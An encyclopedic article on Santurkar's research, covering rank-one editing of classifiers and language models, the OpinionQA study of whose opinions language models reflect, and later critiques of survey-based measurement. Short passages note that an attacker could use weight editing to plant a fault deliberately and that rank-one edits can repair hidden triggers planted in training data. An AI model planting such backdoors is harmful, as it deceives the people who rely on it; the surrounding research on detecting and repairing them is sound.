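Developers who find a bad rule in a classifier usually fine-tune it, which means collecting better examples and training it further. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues instead changed the rule directly in the network's weights. Santurkar and Tsipras are equal first authors. Tsipras's thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness* (2021), also covers this method, along with subpopulation-shift benchmarks.

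The mathematics comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, in which Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited networks that generate images, in one case making trees grow out of church towers. David Bau and Antonio Torralba worked on both that paper and the classifier paper.

Bau and colleagues treat a layer as a memory. Its weights W turn an input vector k, the "key", into an output vector v = Wk, the "value". Each key describes one location in the picture, and similar objects have similar keys. To turn domes into trees, one changes W so that the key for a dome, k\*, produces the value for a tree, v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

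W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys, and Λ is a vector chosen so that W′k\* = v\*. For a purely linear layer, Λ = (v\* − Wk\*)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), which is small if k has little in common with k\*. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so the researchers find Λ by numerical optimisation.

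For classifiers, Santurkar and colleagues get the keys and values from two versions of one picture. In their first test, they took a photograph of a police van and covered the road with a snow texture. The keys are the layer's inputs for the snowy version, and the values are its outputs for the original. After the edit, the layer responds to a snowy road much as it does to a bare one. The method doesn't use the label "police van", so the change should carry over to other vehicles.

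They tested the edit on real photographs of seven road-related classes in snow, such as school buses and fire trucks, with about 20 photographs for most classes. It reduced errors across several classes, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. On 246 ordinary ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer correct classifications.

The second test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a teapot, CLIP calls the teapot an iPod. The researchers made the model treat the written word as blank paper, again from a single example. This corrected every such error on their photographs of six household objects. Fine-tuning several layers corrected most of them, but it also made the model label other images "teapot" and do worse on pictures of real iPods.

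Both tests were small, so the team also built a large artificial one. Software found objects or backgrounds in existing photographs and repainted them, for instance giving wheels a wooden texture. With three examples from one class, editing often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors there than it fixed. But the researchers chose the layer and other settings using a separate, much larger set of repainted images that included those other classes.

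The repainted images also show which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. When the researchers repainted grass, accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while accuracy on collies didn't change.

Santurkar and colleagues warned that the method leaves the person editing to choose the rule. Treating snow as road would be a mistake if some classes can't be recognised without snow. An attacker could also use the method to introduce a fault deliberately.

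### Reliability and side effects

Much of the later work on rank-one editing has been on language models. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes one stored fact at a time, and they report that each edit works in only one direction. A model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. Even after a successful edit, the model generates related claims that are plausible but probably false.

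Choosing where to edit is another difficulty. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model, cites evidence that the best place to change a fact isn't always where researchers locate it. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, found a similar problem in image classifiers, where the effect of an edit varied greatly between layers and no single layer was always best. In both real-world tests, Santurkar and colleagues had edited the last of the layers they considered, though they compared several in the artificial test.

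Yang and colleagues also argue that an edit can damage other associations if the new key contains something absent from the keys used to compute C. C has an inverse only if those existing keys cover every direction, so this argument matters when they don't and the inverse is only approximate. Yang and colleagues recommend rank-one edits for repairing faults where the model has already seen both clean and corrupted examples, such as a hidden trigger planted in its training data. In their experiments, a single cleaned example could be enough for the repair.

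Side effects can be small when the edit is narrow. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), researchers used a barely active unit of a language model to link two randomly chosen words. Where the first word appeared, the second rose from 578th to first in the model's ranking of likely next words. Elsewhere, the second word's rank barely changed, from 778th to 782nd, and the model's average error on other text rose by a quarter of one per cent. But linking two words is a much simpler change than adding a new rule about snow, and an average can hide serious damage to a few cases.

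## Whose opinions language models reflect

Opinion questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter, have no correct answer, so researchers can't score a language model's responses for accuracy. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Esin Durmus, Faisal Ladhak, Cinoo Lee, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead compared models' answers with those of thousands of Americans.

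### How OpinionQA works

The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits the panel's members, about 10,000 people, from random addresses and surveys them repeatedly. The resulting dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers sorted into 23 broad topics and 40 narrower ones. Pew also records panellists' age, income, religion, politics and other traits, so the team could work out how each of 60 demographic groups had answered.

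They tested nine models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict text from the internet. The other five had further training to make them follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The most recent, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly.

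Each model received a question followed by options marked A, B, C and so on. The researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text, set aside the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. This gives a spread of answers that they could compare with the spread among people. The alignment score for one question is

1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two spreads. This is the least movement that turns one spread into the other, if moving everyone by one option costs 1. The full score is the average over all questions.

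Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", people's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model always picks the first option. Then 30% of people would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps to match the model, so W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. The score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

A model that gave each option 25% would have a distance of only 0.5 and a score of 0.83. Although it favors no option, it would score higher than a model that always gives the most popular answer. That makes sense if the aim is to match the whole range of opinion, but it also means that a high score can come from guessing.

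Santurkar and her co-authors used the score to define three measures:

- Representativeness is a model's alignment with the public, or with one group, when the prompt contains only the question.
- Steerability is its alignment with a group when the prompt asks it to answer as a member of that group.
- Consistency is the share of topics on which the group closest to the model is also its closest group overall.

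### What the models' answers looked like

Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the public as a whole than any model did. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change match each other.

The table gives representativeness for some of the groups. The first model, davinci, is a base model.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
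|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and to people with low incomes and little education. The RLHF model was closest to liberals and to people who are well off and well educated. It was further than davinci from every group, including liberals, but had moved less far from liberals than from conservatives. The shift that Santurkar and colleagues describe towards liberal, well-off and well-educated people is therefore relative.

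The model scored badly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%, higher than among Democrats. The researchers also compared it with sharpened versions of each group, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model came close to the sharpened liberals and moderates, a result the researchers called a caricature of those groups.

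One possible cause is the people who rate the answers. OpenAI had reported that the raters for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. That fits the results, but Santurkar and her co-authors said they couldn't confirm the cause because OpenAI hadn't published who rated the answers for its commercial models.

Santurkar and her co-authors named people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent worshippers as groups that all the models represented poorly. The differences are small, though. Davinci scored 0.770 with people aged 65 and over and between 0.785 and 0.795 with younger groups, and the age gap almost disappeared for text-davinci-003.

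The team also tried to steer each model towards 22 groups, using 500 questions on which groups often disagree. The prompts gave the model an earlier survey answer, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to belong to the group. Most models moved slightly closer to the target group, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the disparities remained. After steering, text-davinci-002 was the most balanced, scoring 0.817 with Democrats and 0.812 with Republicans. These results overstate what a user could achieve, because the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts worked best for each question, which requires already knowing the group's answers.

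Consistency ranged from 0.39 to 0.62. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall, were closer to conservatives on religion.

### Should a model match the public?

Santurkar and her co-authors don't recommend training models to raise these scores. A model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They are also wary of steering, which could help personalise a model but might create echo chambers. They offer OpinionQA as a way for developers and users to find out whom a model misrepresents.

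Santurkar was a little less neutral in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, published in May 2023, after she had left her Stanford post. She repeated that OpinionQA "is not a benchmark that should be optimized" and declined to call either political lean good or bad. But she also said of models and human opinion that "they should be more closely aligned". The two positions are compatible if she meant that models should better reflect the range of people's views, but that an exact match isn't the goal. Neither she nor the paper specifies how closely they should align.

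### Option order and forced choices

The most damaging criticism is that the scores may reflect the groups more than the models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. All the models tended to favour option A. When the researchers averaged over different option orders to cancel this bias, base models split their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were still nearer to an even split on 19 of the 25 questions.

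A model that splits its answers evenly will appear to agree most with the most divided groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls as well. The groups closest to the base models were people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and they had the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers.

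Santurkar and her co-authors had checked whether option order affected the results by shuffling the options for each question. Scores fell slightly, but the ranking of models and groups stayed much the same. Text-davinci-003's score fell from 0.718 to 0.703 with Democrats and from 0.679 to 0.656 with Republicans, which slightly widened the gap between the two.

The shuffle doesn't answer the criticism for base models, because an even split across the answers looks the same in any order. Ada, the smallest base model, with 350 million parameters, had the highest overall score after shuffling, 0.814. It is much more likely that ada was choosing answers at random than that it represented Americans' opinions best.

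The finding about RLHF is better supported. How divided a group is doesn't depend on the model, so it can't explain why davinci was closest to the poorest group and text-davinci-003 to the richest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the order of the answer options produced the shift, but the reversal remained when the options were shuffled. Averaging over many orders, as their study did, would be a more thorough check.

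Another objection is that people don't usually talk to chatbots in multiple choice. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, to compare the options two models picked with what the models wrote when asked for, say, a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in open text, and Mistral 7B did the same on 23. The reverse never happened. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes were from left to right, so multiple choice may exaggerate a model's left-wing lean.

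Small changes in wording also affected the model's answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting in which it was tested. Base models may be even more sensitive to wording. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites evidence that their answers vary too much with wording for surveys to measure their bias.

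*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) argues that a questionnaire can also hide a refusal, because a model that would tell a real user it has no opinions still has to pick an option, which researchers then record as a preference. OpinionQA did include Pew's option to refuse, which text-davinci-003 chose about 2% of the time. But the method measures only the probabilities of the answer letters, so it would miss a refusal in the model's own words. The 2026 paper instead uses a simulated user who argues with the model over several turns, sometimes without ever asking for its opinion.

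Santurkar and her co-authors listed the multiple-choice format as a limitation and left open whether the liberal lean would appear in conversation. Some evidence suggests that it does. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt makes many of them more neutral.

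### Other countries and newer models

OpinionQA covers only the United States, in English. Durmus went on to lead a global counterpart, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), which uses Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models match opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. Prompting in the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Steering was less successful in OpinionQA, though the 2025 researchers asked models to estimate the spread of answers instead of calculating it from the probabilities of the answer letters.

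*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) comes closest to repeating the original test on a newer model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, very close to text-davinci-003's results. The paper mainly studies fine-tuning and shows how easily it can change these scores. Models fine-tuned on left-leaning material about either the economy or music also shifted their answers on guns, family life and sexual harassment.

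Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided the problem of option order by having models answer 59 of Pew's economic questions in free text, as if in an interview. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's categories. They compared three base models with versions that had further training, and the base models were closer to the public in every case. For the largest pair, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.443 for the base model and 0.643 for the trained one, compared with 0.582 for an even split. The base models did better than guessing, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had not found with multiple choice. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the trained ones roughly doubled them.

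When asked to estimate how the public would answer, however, the trained models usually did better than the base ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a distance of 0.267. So a model can estimate how opinion is spread and still fail to reproduce the spread when it answers as one respondent at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same with GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions from a different US survey. In 77% of 1,680 comparisons, asking the model for the whole distribution gave a closer match than asking it to pose as individuals.

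Newer models still show the collapse into a single answer. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), researchers had GPT-6-sol answer five Pew questions as a large set of invented Americans. On three of the five, 97 to 100% of them gave the same answer. The results differed from Pew's by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 28 for the older GPT-4.1-mini, though five questions are too few to rank the two models.

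OpenAI measures something different. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests as too narrow and uses about 500 open-ended prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
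- covering one side more than another
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT‑5 than in its earlier models, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users. A version of GPT‑5 graded the answers, so an outside check would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's test is meant to measure neutrality, whereas OpinionQA measures how closely a model's opinions resemble the public's. A chatbot that sets out both sides of every dispute could do well on OpenAI's test and badly on OpinionQA. OpenAI's article doesn't name Santurkar, and her work on o1 is not evidence that she contributed to the article.

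### Captions, training data and HELM

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, tested the value of captions by comparing CLIP, which learns from captioned images, with SimCLR, which learns to match altered versions of the same image. Earlier comparisons had mixed up the effect of captions with differences in data and design, so the team used the same images, image network and image alterations for both. They then measured how well the learned features worked for other classification tasks. On about 120,000 images with careful captions, CLIP averaged 57.5% accuracy and SimCLR 56.0%. CLIP reached 61.3% when each image had five captions and one was picked at random at each training step. With uncurated captions from the photo site Flickr, CLIP did worse than SimCLR below about 500,000 images and better above that, and giving SimCLR more images didn't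 close the gap. One carefully captioned image helped CLIP about as much as five from Flickr, where people rarely describe what the picture already shows.

*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023), which Sang Michael Xie led and wrote with Santurkar, Tengyu Ma and Liang, presents a way to choose training text that takes little computation. The method starts with a large collection of mixed text and a small sample of the desired kind. It counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in each document, then estimates the probability of those counts in the desired text (p) and in the collection (q). It is more likely to pick documents with a higher ratio p/q. Selecting 100 million documents took 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. Models trained from scratch on text selected to resemble Wikipedia and books scored 2 to 2.5 points higher on GLUE, a benchmark of language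 understanding, than models trained on random text or on text chosen with a common filter. For specialist subjects, the method did about as well as experts who chose the text by hand, averaging 83.8 against 83.5 over eight tasks.

Santurkar also worked on HELM, or *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which evaluates models in 16 core scenarios with seven categories of metric.
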